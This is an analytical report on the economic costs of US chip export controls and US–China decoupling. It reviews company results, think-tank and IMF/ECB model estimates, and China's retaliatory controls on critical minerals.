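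A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in all future years, so the $130 billion isn't comparable to a year's lost sales. Investors can be wrong, but the later falls in revenue and profit suggest that they were right to expect some damage. The study can't show whether they judged its size correctly.

The total also leaves out the controls that matter most for AI chips, the October 2022 rules. It covers only additions to BIS's lists, whereas those rules restricted whole categories of chips and equipment. An event study of the rules would have only one announcement, so it would be hard to separate their effect from that of other chip industry news that week.

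### What the chip companies report

Nvidia's losses on its H20 chip followed directly from a control. After the US government required a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it no longer expected to use, as few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

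NVIDIA's business has since grown so much that these sums look small. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, a forecast that assumes no sales of data centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

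The American controls don't fully explain that zero. The United States now licenses the H200, and Beijing is holding up most shipments. But Chinese officials may be doing so partly because the controls led them to conclude that they couldn't rely on American suppliers.

Nvidia may still be giving up a lot of revenue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that China was a $50 billion market. His estimate may be high because he wanted to sell there, and Nvidia would have had to share the market with Huawei and others. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year, so even the whole $50 billion would add only 11%. If Nvidia is short of chips, each one it sells to China is one fewer it can sell elsewhere, so the control costs it little.

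Toolmakers' sales to China rose for a while after the controls began. The American company Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Yet China's share of its revenue reached 42% in the year to June 2024, up from 31% two years earlier. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, despite Dutch controls on its most advanced machines.

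Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment that was still legal partly because they expected further restrictions, so some of this revenue may have come at the expense of sales in later years. Demand elsewhere has also grown. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment rose 15% to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association.

### Who gets the sales that American firms lose?

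Crosignani and colleagues found that after Chinese companies were put on US export control lists, they formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from their existing suppliers outside the United States. Those foreign suppliers' revenues rose, especially in countries allied with the United States.

The study's example, ASML, fits poorly because no American company makes competing lithography machines, so ASML's extra sales can't have directly replaced American ones. A Japanese maker of etching tools would be a better example, since it competes with Lam and Applied Materials.

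Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's economists, has debated what follows from this with two CSIS experts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman. In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli calls export controls "clearly a self-inflicted wound" if the United States wants to keep leverage over China, because they reduce Chinese dependence on American suppliers. Girishankar and Borman accept that the controls cost American companies sales, but think the companies' position relative to competitors matters more. Losing a sale to Huawei does little lasting harm if foreign companies can't sell to it either, so they want allies to adopt the same controls. Borman has a stake in defending the rules, since he was a senior BIS official when the agency wrote many of them.

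The study's findings support both sides on this point. American firms did lose business to foreign ones, as Macchiavelli says, but while allies mostly had no matching controls. Since 2023 Japan and the Netherlands have restricted some of the same equipment, which should leave less for their companies to gain but doesn't bring back the Chinese customers that American companies lost.

### From lost sales to lost research

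Chip companies spend an unusually large share of their revenue on research, and this is the basis of the most serious warning about the controls. The feared chain has four steps:

1. A company loses its Chinese customers.
2. With less revenue, it spends less on research.
3. A few years later its products are worse than they would have been.
4. Customers in other countries switch to competitors, which reduces revenue again.

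If this happened across the industry, the controls would weaken the technological lead that they are meant to protect.

In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, published a model of the first two steps. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* starts from 2024, when American companies sold about $77 billion of chips to China, half of what China bought. It assumes that they lose 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of those sales. The 10% scenario represents Entity List controls, and the 100% scenario represents a complete ban on sales. ITIF did not estimate these percentages from the effects of actual controls.

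To get from sales to research, the model uses the share of revenue that the American chip industry spent on research in 2024:

lost research = lost sales × 17.7%

The table compares this calculation with the figures that ITIF published.

| Scenario | First-year sales lost | Lost sales × 17.7% | ITIF's figure for lost research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (10%) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |
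| Partial break (25%) | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | about $3 billion |
| Considerable break (50%) | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | about $7 billion |
| Full break (100%) | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | about $14 billion |

The figures match, so the research loss is a fixed proportion of the sales loss that ITIF assumed at the start. In a full break, research spending would fall from $56 billion to about $43 billion. The model does not include the last two steps of the chain. The yearly loss of sales to China grows to $84 billion five years after a full break only because ITIF expects that market to grow, not because American chips become worse.

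ITIF also estimates who would take over the $77 billion of lost sales. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion, mainland Chinese firms $9 billion and firms in the rest of the world $5 billion. Mainland Chinese firms would get only 12% of the lost sales in the first year.

For each type of chip, the model removes the American companies and divides their sales among the other countries in proportion to those countries' existing market shares. This assumes that foreign companies have spare capacity and make equally suitable products. It also assumes that the United States does not use its foreign direct product rule, although in practice it does.

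The South Korean figure is particularly doubtful. ITIF assumes that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market in every type of chip, so it estimates that they would lose $20 billion of memory sales, $16 billion of it to South Korea. But Micron, by far the largest American memory maker, had worldwide sales of only about $25 billion in its 2024 financial year. American companies must have sold China much less memory than ITIF assumes, and more of other chips, so South Korea would probably gain less and other countries more. The total American loss would not change.

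ITIF estimates that full decoupling would eliminate more than 80,000 jobs in the American chip industry, assuming that employment falls by the same percentage as sales. In the New York Fed study, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and they cut 6.6% of their staff, about three quarters as much. Applying that ratio to ITIF's estimate would give about 64,000 lost jobs. This figure is still rough because a company may respond differently to losing a quarter of its sales than to losing a tenth.

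### A forecast from 2020

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had modelled the whole chain five years earlier in a study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies and lobbies for access to foreign markets. BCG says it alone was responsible for the conclusions.

In the BCG report *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) describe a "virtuous circle" in which high sales pay for research, and research produces better chips that sell at higher margins. American companies had 48% of the world market in 2018 and spent almost twice as much on chip research as the rest of the world combined. Varas and Varadarajan warn that losing the lead would turn this circle into a "downward spiral".

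The study had two main scenarios. In one, the United States kept the Entity List restrictions of early 2020, and Chinese companies reacted by moving more than half of their American purchases to other suppliers. In the other, the United States banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. BCG expected the effects within three to five years, between 2023 and 2025. The last column of the table gives the actual 2025 figures from *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written by SIA's research director.

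| American chip companies | 2018 | Forecast with existing restrictions | Forecast with a full ban | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% |
| Sales | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion |
| Research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion |

Market share is the fairest comparison, because BCG's dollar figures assume a market the size of 2018's, and world chip sales have since grown by about two thirds. The US share rose, though BCG had projected a fall. It was 50.2% in 2023, according to SIA (2024), and by 2025 it was at its highest since 1984. BCG's first scenario also assumed milder controls than those that followed, since the United States tightened them repeatedly after 2020.

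The forecast failed partly because Chinese customers did not leave as quickly as BCG expected. By ITIF's count, American companies still supplied half of the Chinese market in 2024. Chinese buyers could in principle find other suppliers for many products, but a manufacturer that has designed a machine around an American chip can't easily swap the chip for another.

BCG also expected large losses outside the direct trade with China. Chinese customers accounted for about 23% of world demand in 2018, or $109 billion. If American companies had their usual 48% share of that, they sold about $52 billion to Chinese customers. BCG expected the full ban to cost them $83 billion, so more than a third of the loss would have come from lost sales to other customers. There has been no full ban, so this part of the forecast has not been tested.

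Losing Chinese customers matters little to the American chip industry's total sales when demand elsewhere is growing this fast. Sales rose by about $107 billion in 2025, more than the $77 billion they would lose in ITIF's scenario of a full break with China. The AI boom, which few people foresaw in 2020, may still have hidden the damage BCG predicted. A national market share can rise because one company does extremely well while others lose ground, and without the controls the American share might now be even higher than 53.4%.

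The boom has also made ITIF's model out of date. ITIF expected that, without a break with China, American companies would sell $396 billion of chips and spend $72 billion on research five years after its 2024 starting point. They exceeded both figures in the first year. A full break might now cost them more than $77 billion, because the Chinese market has probably grown too, but they could also bear the loss more easily.

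### Did affected companies cut their research?

Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, tested the link between export controls and research spending at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. It used transcripts of earnings calls to sort the companies by whether managers said the 2019 Huawei listing or the October 2022 rules had affected them, then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each control.

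| Control | Group | Research spending | Patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | affected | up about 30% | up 21% |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | not affected | up about 30% | up 12% |
| October 2022 rules | affected | up 68% | not yet available |
| October 2022 rules | not affected | up 27% | not yet available |

Schumacher found no company whose managers said the 2019 controls had reduced its innovation. He concludes that there is no substantial evidence of harm so far.

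The figures for 2022 are too favorable to measure the controls' effect. Taken literally, a difference-in-differences calculation implies that the October 2022 rules raised research spending by 41 percentage points (68 − 27), which is hard to believe. The rules restricted the chips and tools used for AI, so the companies they affected were the ones that profited most from the AI boom after ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later. Schumacher gives this explanation first, but he also mentions government subsidies, the companies' strong market positions and the fact that they kept their most advanced customers, such as the big American cloud companies.

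The 2019 comparison is more informative, because the AI boom hadn't started and the two groups increased their research by the same amount. But Huawei was only one customer, and most large chip companies could do without its business. The index also contains only firms that were still successful in September 2024, so it might leave out a company that had shrunk badly after losing Chinese customers.

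The New York Fed study offers some indirect support. Affected suppliers cut staff but did not significantly reduce their investment in buildings and equipment, which suggests that managers saw the loss as a setback rather than a reason to change their long-term plans. The study did not report research spending. Comparing the research budgets of its affected suppliers with those of similar exporters would test the feared chain better than either study does.

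### When lost sales would reduce research

The ITIF calculation uses the average share of revenue that American chip companies spend on research, which is 17.7%. A company that loses a dollar of sales won't necessarily cut its research budget by 17.7 cents, since a very profitable company can accept lower profits instead.

Revenue from more sales to China would probably have gone mainly to Nvidia's shareholders, because a lack of money wasn't limiting the company's research budget. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and its net income was $65.3 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks, twice the research spending that ITIF expects the whole American chip industry to lose in a year after a full break with China. Nvidia's operating expenses had risen by 57% over the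 year, while its revenue had doubled.

The link between lost sales and research cuts should be stronger at companies with low profits, little cash or expensive debt. The New York Fed study found that banks tightened their terms for affected suppliers, and a company that can't borrow cheaply may have to cut research after losing a big customer. Makers of older chips, such as those used in cars and factory equipment, also benefit less directly from AI. But the controls mostly don't restrict sales of older chips, so these companies are more exposed to Chinese competition and Beijing's decisions than to American rules. China banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023, and Micron plans to stop supplying server chips there, according to ITIF.

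Toolmakers may be the most vulnerable of the large companies. China has been one of their biggest markets, and their Chinese competitors are improving quickly in etching and deposition. If Congress or allied governments extended the controls to more equipment, toolmakers would lose sales that are still legal. New factories outside China may make up for some of the lost sales, as they have since 2025, but orders for chipmaking equipment have always risen and fallen sharply with the market for chips.

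The main reason to be cautious about the good results so far is timing. A new generation of chips takes several years to develop, so research cuts made in 2023 might only now be affecting products, and the CSIS comparison ends two years after the October 2022 rules. If spending on AI data centres fell sharply, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt American companies more, and companies that can now easily fund their research might have to cut some of it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues for pairing targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation. Public money could fund some of the research that lost sales would have paid for, but it would be wasted on companies like Nvidia that can easily fund their own.

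## What would a full break cost advanced manufacturing and the wider economy?

In most economic models, a complete break between China and the Western economies makes both sides permanently poorer, and China loses more. Predicted American losses range from about half a percent to several percent of national income. A break that covers only electronics or a few strategic industries would cost at most about a third as much. Nobody has observed such a break, and the predictions depend heavily on how quickly the modellers expect buyers to find new suppliers.

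### From trade shares to lost income

Forecasters start from an input–output table, which records how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. They raise the cost of trade between two countries or blocs until nearly all of it stops, work out how buyers and producers would adjust, and compare the resulting incomes with what they would be without the break.

A short formula captures much of the logic. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, point out that the standard trade models all lead to some version of it, despite their different assumptions:

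new real income / old real income = (new domestic share / old domestic share)^(−1/ε)

The domestic share is the fraction of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how easily buyers switch suppliers. If ε is 4, a 1% rise in the cost of trading with a country reduces trade with it by about 4%.

Suppose a break raises the domestic share from 0.80 to 0.85. If ε is 4, the formula gives

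(0.85 / 0.80)^(−1/4) = 0.985

so the country loses about 1.5% of its income. If ε is 1, the result is 0.941, a loss of about 6%. In both cases the country now makes things that it used to buy abroad because they were cheaper or better. A high elasticity means that the domestic versions are close substitutes, so the switch does little harm.

The elasticity differs between products. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses 2.6 for electrical equipment and machinery and 8.0 for transport equipment. The shift from 0.80 to 0.85 would cost 2.3% of income if every product were like electrical equipment and 0.8% if every product were like transport equipment, so breaking off trade in electronics is relatively costly.

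The elasticity also grows with time, because companies need months or years to test a new supplier's parts and redesign products around them. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) collects estimates for different periods. After President Trump's first tariffs on China, the elasticity was about 1.5 within a year, roughly double its level in the first two months. Most long-run estimates lie between 3 and 5.

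### A sudden break and a slow one

Baqaee and colleagues used these elasticities to predict what Germany would lose if all trade stopped between a Western bloc (the G7 and the rest of the European Union) and a bloc of China and Russia. Neutral countries could still trade with both.

| Time after the break | Trade elasticity | German loss |
|---|---|---|
| First few months | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| One year | 1.5 | 3.0% |
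| Three years | 3 | 1.7% |
| Long run | 4 | 1.3% |

The long-run loss is fairly small because Germany's imports from China were only 2.3% of its total national spending in 2019, and its exports to China 2.6%. But the loss recurs every year and is larger than the fall in output in any German recession since the Second World War except those of 2009 and 2020.

The simple formula gives similar results. If Germany replaced all its Chinese imports with its own products, its domestic share would rise from roughly 0.680 to 0.703. That would cost 0.8% of income at an elasticity of 4 and 6.4% at an elasticity of 0.5. The full model, which has 56 industries in each country, gives 1.3% and 5.0%. This similarity suggests that the elasticity matters more than most of the model's other details.

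In the long run, the United States loses 0.5% in this scenario, Japan 1.2% and China 2.1%. China loses more than the other two because the Western bloc accounts for a much larger share of China's trade than China does of American or Japanese trade.

A gradual break costs less than a sudden one. If trade shrinks by a few percent at a time, companies have to replace only a few suppliers at short notice. Baqaee and colleagues therefore compare a gradual reduction in Western dependence on China to an insurance premium, a small regular cost that limits the damage if, for example, a conflict over Taiwan suddenly ended all trade. This is a good argument for finding other suppliers for goods now bought from China, but a much weaker one for export controls, which mainly reduce China's dependence on Western goods.

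The German figures leave out the recession that a sudden break would probably cause, as laid-off workers spend less and other businesses lose customers. Based on studies of the loss of Russian gas in 2022, Baqaee and colleagues suggest such a recession could add about 30% to the short-run loss, bringing it to 6.5% in the first few months.

*The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, a European Central Bank working paper by Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, includes some of these frictions in its model. It divides the world into Western and Eastern blocs based on countries' votes at the United Nations, then simulates an end to trade between them in parts and materials, but not in finished goods. In the long run, world welfare (total spending, adjusted for prices) falls by about 2%. If wages can't fall and companies can hardly swap one input for another, the loss is about five times as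 large, because employers cut jobs instead of pay. Consumer prices rise by 1.8% in the first case and 8.4% in the second.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates much smaller losses for the two main rivals. Its model cuts one trading relationship at a time while all other trade continues. It keeps prices fixed and assumes that 30% of the displaced trade is not redirected to new partners. The losses are shares of gross economic activity, which includes sales between companies as well as final sales, so they aren't quite the same as shares of GDP.

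| Country that stops trading with China | Its own loss | China's loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Germany | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Japan | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan | 7.4% | 0.6% |

The losses are almost proportional to the share of lost trade assumed to find no new partner, so raising that share from 30% to 60% would roughly double them. The differences between countries are more robust than the estimated size of the losses. They matter for advanced manufacturing because South Korea, Taiwan and Japan make most of the memory, advanced processors and chipmaking tools that China can't yet replace. A break with China would cost these partners much more than it would cost the United States, which needs their cooperation.

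In the American case, China's largest losses are in computers and electronics, followed by textiles and clothing. The largest American losses are in wholesale and retail trade, professional services and finance, which distribute and pay for Chinese goods. American manufacturers are also hurt because some can't get all the parts they need.

### When ideas stop crossing borders

The losses so far come from dearer goods and missing parts. A break could also slow the spread of knowledge, which would reduce growth for years. Cerdeiro and colleagues included this in their 2021 study, where a technological break does damage through three channels:

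- Trade in high-tech goods collapses, so exporters lose income and importers pay more for equipment.
- Workers and capital move into industries in which the country is less productive.
- Companies learn less from research done on the other side.

To estimate the third channel, they measured how much research spending in each of seven leading countries had raised productivity in the other six. They gave more weight to research a country could easily draw on, judging by the factors that predict which foreign patents its inventors cite. Between 2000 and 2013, foreign research added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in each of these countries. In the model, knowledge stops flowing between the separated countries for eight years, and growth then recovers over three. If a country loses 0.2 percentage points of growth a year for eight years, for example, its productivity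 stays about 1.6% lower permanently.

With all three channels included, many economies lose around 5% of GDP, which is a large loss for a scenario that ends trade only in electronics, machinery and transport equipment. The knowledge channel is a major reason for this. When other countries also have to take sides, that channel costs the United States more than either of the other two.

The cost of a break depends as much on whether other countries must choose a side as on who starts it. The table shows the long-run change in output from the second channel alone, the shift into less productive industries.

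| Scenario | United States | China | Germany | South Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States and China break | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Every other country joins whichever of the two it trades with more | −0.7% | −1.4% | −3.3% | −2.0% | +0.8% |
| OECD countries break with China, and the rest choose | −0.3% | −3.9% | −0.5% | −3.0% | +0.3% |

The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. In the second scenario, Germany loses more than either of the two countries that began the break. Mexico gains in all three scenarios because it trades mostly with the United States and takes over some of China's sales there.

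Góes and Bekkers give lost knowledge an even larger role. In their model, companies improve by learning from the imported parts and machines they use, so a country that loses its most advanced suppliers falls further behind every year. They simulated an almost complete end to trade between an Eastern and a Western bloc, and a 32-percentage-point rise in tariffs between them. By 2040, Eastern countries lose 8 to 12% of their real income and Western countries lose 1 to 8%. India loses 7 to 10% when the model includes learning, but only 1 to 2% when it doesn't. Western countries can still learn from each other, so nearly all their losses come from more expensive goods.

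The model probably overstates what China would lose, because companies in it learn only as a by-product of importing and can't decide to do more research. Chinese manufacturers that lost access to American goods in 2007 did more research and filed more patents, although their sales still fell. Other countries also had less to learn from China in the years these models use. The IMF economists scaled down their figure for China's research spending because the country had produced relatively few international patents by the early 2010s. If Chinese research is more valuable now, the United States has more to lose from a break than the 2021 study suggests.

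### Bringing production home

Governments more often speak of "de-risking" than of a full break. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024), another IMF study, models two versions of it. In reshoring, China and the OECD countries buy more from their own producers and less from everyone else. In friend-shoring, they buy less from each other and more from third countries. Each shift is large enough to roughly undo the changes in OECD countries' trade since 2000, just before China joined the World Trade Organization.

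Reshoring reduces world GDP by 4.5% in the long run. China loses 6.9%, and OECD economies lose between 3.8% and 10.2%. Southeast Asian countries lose over 9% on average, even though their own policies don't change, because they depend on selling parts to both sides.

These losses are large compared with the shift in trade. The domestic share of spending rises by only 3 percentage points for parts and investment goods and by 1 point for consumer goods. One reason is that Cerdeiro and colleagues assume buyers respond weakly to prices even in the long run. If foreign parts in international supply chains become 1% more expensive relative to domestic ones, the ratio of foreign to domestic purchases falls by only 0.8%. The German study's long-run assumptions imply a fall of about 5%. Costs also build up in the IMF model because a more expensive part raises the cost of every product that contains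 it, including other parts.

Friend-shoring costs the world 1.8% of GDP if governments use non-tariff barriers, such as extra rules and paperwork, which waste resources without raising revenue. It costs only 0.4% if they tax their rivals' exports and spend the money on subsidies for friendly suppliers. In that case the United States gains slightly, while China still loses 4.2%. The method governments use to divert trade can therefore matter as much as the amount they divert. Export controls are closer to non-tariff barriers, because companies spend money on lawyers and licences and lose time to delays, without raising any revenue for the public.

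The same study examined how cutting off trade in narrow sectors affects product quality. The economists inferred quality from American import data. If two countries sell a product at the same price, the one that sells more, after adjusting for the size of each country, probably makes the better version. They then assumed that China and the OECD could no longer buy each other's products but could buy fairly good ones from the rest of the world.

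| Products cut off | Fall in quality of China's inputs | Fall in quality of OECD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 5% | 0% |
| Environmental goods | 11% | 5% |
| All goods | about 8% | about 8% |

Semiconductor restrictions are thus unusually one-sided in their effects, whereas a general break would reduce quality about equally on both sides. But the 5% figure is of little use for estimating the effects of the present chip controls. Taiwan isn't an OECD member, so the calculation includes its chips among the substitutes that China can buy, even though the foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from supplying China with the most advanced AI chips. The calculation also leaves out China's ability to develop better products of its own.

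### Aviation, chemicals and medical devices

Economy-wide models combine many products into broad industries. The best-known estimates for particular American industries come from a 2021 study of four of them by Rhodium Group with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby many of whose members sell to China. Caixin Global (2021) reported the main results.

| Industry | Assumed change | Predicted American loss |
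|---|---|---|
| Aviation | no access to the Chinese market | $51 billion of output a year |
| Semiconductors | no access to the Chinese market | $54–124 billion of output, 100,000 jobs at risk |
| Chemicals | tariffs | up to $38 billion of output, nearly 100,000 jobs |
| Medical devices | lost market share | $23.6 billion of revenue a year |

The study also estimated a total aviation loss of $875 billion by 2038, which is about 17 years of losses at $51 billion a year. The total adds only that the loss was expected to last. In practice, Boeing might sell some of the aircraft elsewhere, because Airbus, its only large rival, already has years of orders to fill and couldn't quickly supply China as well.

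ITIF's later estimate of the chip sales lost in a full break falls within the range for semiconductors.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chemicals Fact Sheet*, tariffs would raise costs for American chemical producers just as they lost Chinese customers, so they would have to cut investment and research, and European and Chinese competitors would catch up. Forecasters feared the same for the chip industry, but record demand for AI chips has so far prevented it. The warning is more plausible for chemical companies because they have no comparable boom to make up for lost sales.

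The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling* estimated that 25% tariffs on all trade between the two countries would cost the U.S. economy $190 billion a year by 2025, or about 0.6% of GDP. Fewer Chinese students and tourists would reduce exports of services by up to $30 billion a year. The fact sheet warns that such figures aren't "compatible with each other" or adjusted to the same year, so one can't simply add them up. Rhodium Group's *Understanding US-China Decoupling* also cautioned that economics can't give a precise answer when so many things could change at once.

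The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) presented the industry results as the effect of "complete disengagement" in each sector. They are a useful measure of what is at stake, but they would be far too high as forecasts of present policy, because American companies may still sell most aircraft, chemicals and medical equipment to China.

### Why the predictions differ so much

| Study | What stops | Period | Predicted loss |
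|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattathiripad and Veetil | all US–China trade | short run | United States 0.6%, China 1.4% |
| Baqaee and colleagues | all trade between the West and China or Russia | long run | United States 0.5%, China 2.1% |
| Attinasi and colleagues | trade in parts and materials between East and West | long run | world 2% |
| Attinasi and colleagues | the same | short run | world about 10% |
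| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2021 | high-tech trade and the flow of knowledge | about ten years | around 5% for many economies |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2024 | part of all foreign trade (reshoring) | long run | world 4.5% |
| Góes and Bekkers | nearly all trade between East and West | by 2040 | West 1–8%, East 8–12% |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in which trade is cut off. Bhattathiripad and Veetil end only trade between the United States and China, so American buyers can turn to Vietnam or Mexico, which can still buy Chinese parts. Such indirect routes disappear when half the world stops trading with the other half. Attinasi and colleagues also modeled a break between regional free trade areas, in which even friendly countries lose access to each other's parts. World losses rose to 3.1% in the long run and 15.2% in the short run.

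Modellers would disagree about how people adapt even if they used the same scenario. The German study's losses fall by three quarters between the first months and the long run only because the elasticity rises, while the IMF's reshoring losses stay high because its elasticities stay low. Including lost learning can multiply the estimated losses again, especially for poorer countries. There is good evidence that trade spreads knowledge, but much less on how quickly a country could replace that knowledge through its own research.

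*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), which considers how fragmentation slows investment in AI, puts the loss at 0.42 to 1.02% of lifetime consumption at roughly the degree of fragmentation the world has had since 2022. It cites a similar IMF range from 2025, of 0.4 to 1% of world output. The consultancy NERA, which did the modelling for a 2026 World Economic Forum report, also concludes that fragmentation is already reducing world GDP. These estimates describe the present, but they are still calculations from models and don't settle the matter.

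The largest figure in the recent debate comes from the consultancy EY. *Trump has tried to decouple from China* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports EY's estimate that ending American reliance on China would cost the United States nearly $14 trillion. That is close to half of a year's American GDP, so it can't be a yearly loss like those the other studies predict. It would be easier to reconcile with them if it were a total over many years. The German study puts the American loss at 0.5% of GDP, or about $150 billion a year. At that rate, losses would take more than 90 years to reach $14 trillion, so EY must also be assuming a far costlier transition.

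### Blunt breaks and targeted ones

Two of the studies compare a general break with one limited to certain industries. Góes and Bekkers found that ending trade only in electronic equipment would cost countries 0.4 to 1.9% of real income, while a general break would cost the hardest-hit regions 8 to 12%. Under the narrower break, China's electronics industry would lose about as much productivity as in a general break, but its other industries would lose very little.

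Attinasi and colleagues limited the break to metals, machinery, vehicles, and electrical and optical equipment, which they treat as strategic. The table compares the results with those for a break in all industries.

| Break between East and West | Fall in world imports | Fall in world welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All industries, long run | 19% | 2% |
| Strategic industries, long run | 6% | 0.7% |
| All industries, short run | 30% | about 10% |
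| Strategic industries, short run | 9% | 2.9% |

The targeted break costs about a third as much as the full break because it stops about a third as much trade. In both cases, each 1% of world imports lost reduces welfare by about 0.3% in the short run and about 0.1% in the long run. Since the trade cut by targeting is just as valuable as the rest, a government gets more security for the same economic cost only if it targets trade that matters more than average for security.

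There is some reason to expect a small break to do proportionally less damage than a full one. In the 2026 model of AI investment, losses rise faster than the degree of fragmentation, so the last steps towards a full break do more damage than the first. The German study follows a similar logic, in which companies can replace a few suppliers more easily than many at once.

Even these targeted scenarios cover much more trade than the present chip controls. The electronics scenario includes phones, laptops and household devices, which China still exports to the West in huge quantities. The direct cost of the chip controls to whole economies should therefore be well below that scenario's 0.4 to 1.9%. The proposed ban on Chinese vehicles would come closer to the European Central Bank's scenario because it covers a whole industry.

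Losing a small share of trade can do a lot of damage if nobody else sells the product. Baqaee and colleagues note that some imported metals account for a tiny part of German spending but are hard to replace. A model that averages over a whole industry treats a rare-earth magnet much like any other metal part, so it can miss the shortages that China's retaliation has caused. But losing a supplier can also do less damage than expected. When Germany lost most of its Russian gas in 2022, companies found more substitutes than they had thought possible, and the chain of factory closures that some economists and business groups had predicted didn't happen. Gas from different countries is interchangeable, however, while a replacement chip may need a new circuit board and new software.

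### What the models leave out

The IMF's 2021 study doesn't model lower foreign investment, or the subsidies that governments might offer to replace lost technology. Both could be large in advanced manufacturing. The study also warns that the two sides might develop incompatible technical standards. A telecoms company that had built its network to one standard couldn't easily return to suppliers that used the other, so the losses could last even if governments later lifted their restrictions.

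The models also rely on old data. The German study uses trade data from 2014, the European Central Bank's study uses data from 2017, and the IMF's 2024 study uses mostly 2018 data. China and Russia produced 15% of world GDP in 2014 and about 22% in 2022, so a break with them might now cost more. The newest table, from 2022, predates the boom in AI chips, which has made the whole economy more dependent on Taiwanese chips. A break that endangered the supply of those chips would cost far more than lost trade with China.

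None of the studies puts a value on security, although it is the main reason for the controls. They also count some intended effects as losses. In the IMF's 2024 model, friend-shoring reduces world GDP by 1.8%, and China's losses account for 1.2 percentage points of that. Some supporters of the controls would regard part of China's loss as a benefit, because a poorer China could spend less on its armed forces. Others want to slow only particular technologies and gain nothing from poorer Chinese households.

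A full break might also make the world less safe. Góes and Bekkers cite the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that close trade makes war more expensive and therefore less likely. If they are right, cutting the remaining ties would give both governments one less reason to avoid a conflict. The models don't include that risk either.

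## What has Chinese retaliation cost manufacturers?

In 2025 Chinese export controls stopped car production in several countries and left foreign buyers paying nearly 40 times the Chinese price for one rare earth. The spring stoppages followed American tariffs, and the autumn ones arose from a dispute over the Entity List. In models, losing Chinese supplies of any one of the controlled minerals for a year costs the United States at most about $4.5 billion. That loss is small for the whole economy but falls heavily on the few industries that need the mineral.

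### What China can withhold

Chipmakers use gallium compounds in the radio amplifiers of phones, in fast chargers and in LEDs. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals, and manufacturers use several of them to make the strong, light magnets in electric motors, loudspeakers and missiles.

China has produced more than 90% of the world's newly extracted gallium since 2014, and it supplies about 60% of the world's germanium. It also mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and processes about 90%.

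Geology explains only part of this, since most rare earths are fairly common. They are hard to separate from one another, and their ores often contain radioactive thorium. China began to subsidise rare earth exports in 1985, and its low wages and loose environmental rules drove mines and refineries elsewhere out of business.

Gallium and germanium are by-products. Refiners extract gallium from the liquid used to refine bauxite into alumina, and germanium from zinc smelting residues and coal ash. An alumina refinery earns so little from gallium that it won't process more bauxite just because the gallium price has doubled, so supply outside China grows slowly.

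China can also withhold older chips. Its factories make them in large numbers, and foreign companies send many of their own chips there for packaging.

### Which measures answered chip rules?

China's official notices usually cite national security and don't name a provocation. The timing often suggests one.

| Announced | Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, three days earlier |
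| October 2023 | licences for graphite | tighter US chip rules, three days earlier |
| August 2024 | licences for antimony | no obvious trigger |
| December 2024 | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | a new 10% US tariff, the same day |
| April 2025 | licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | much higher US tariffs, two days earlier |
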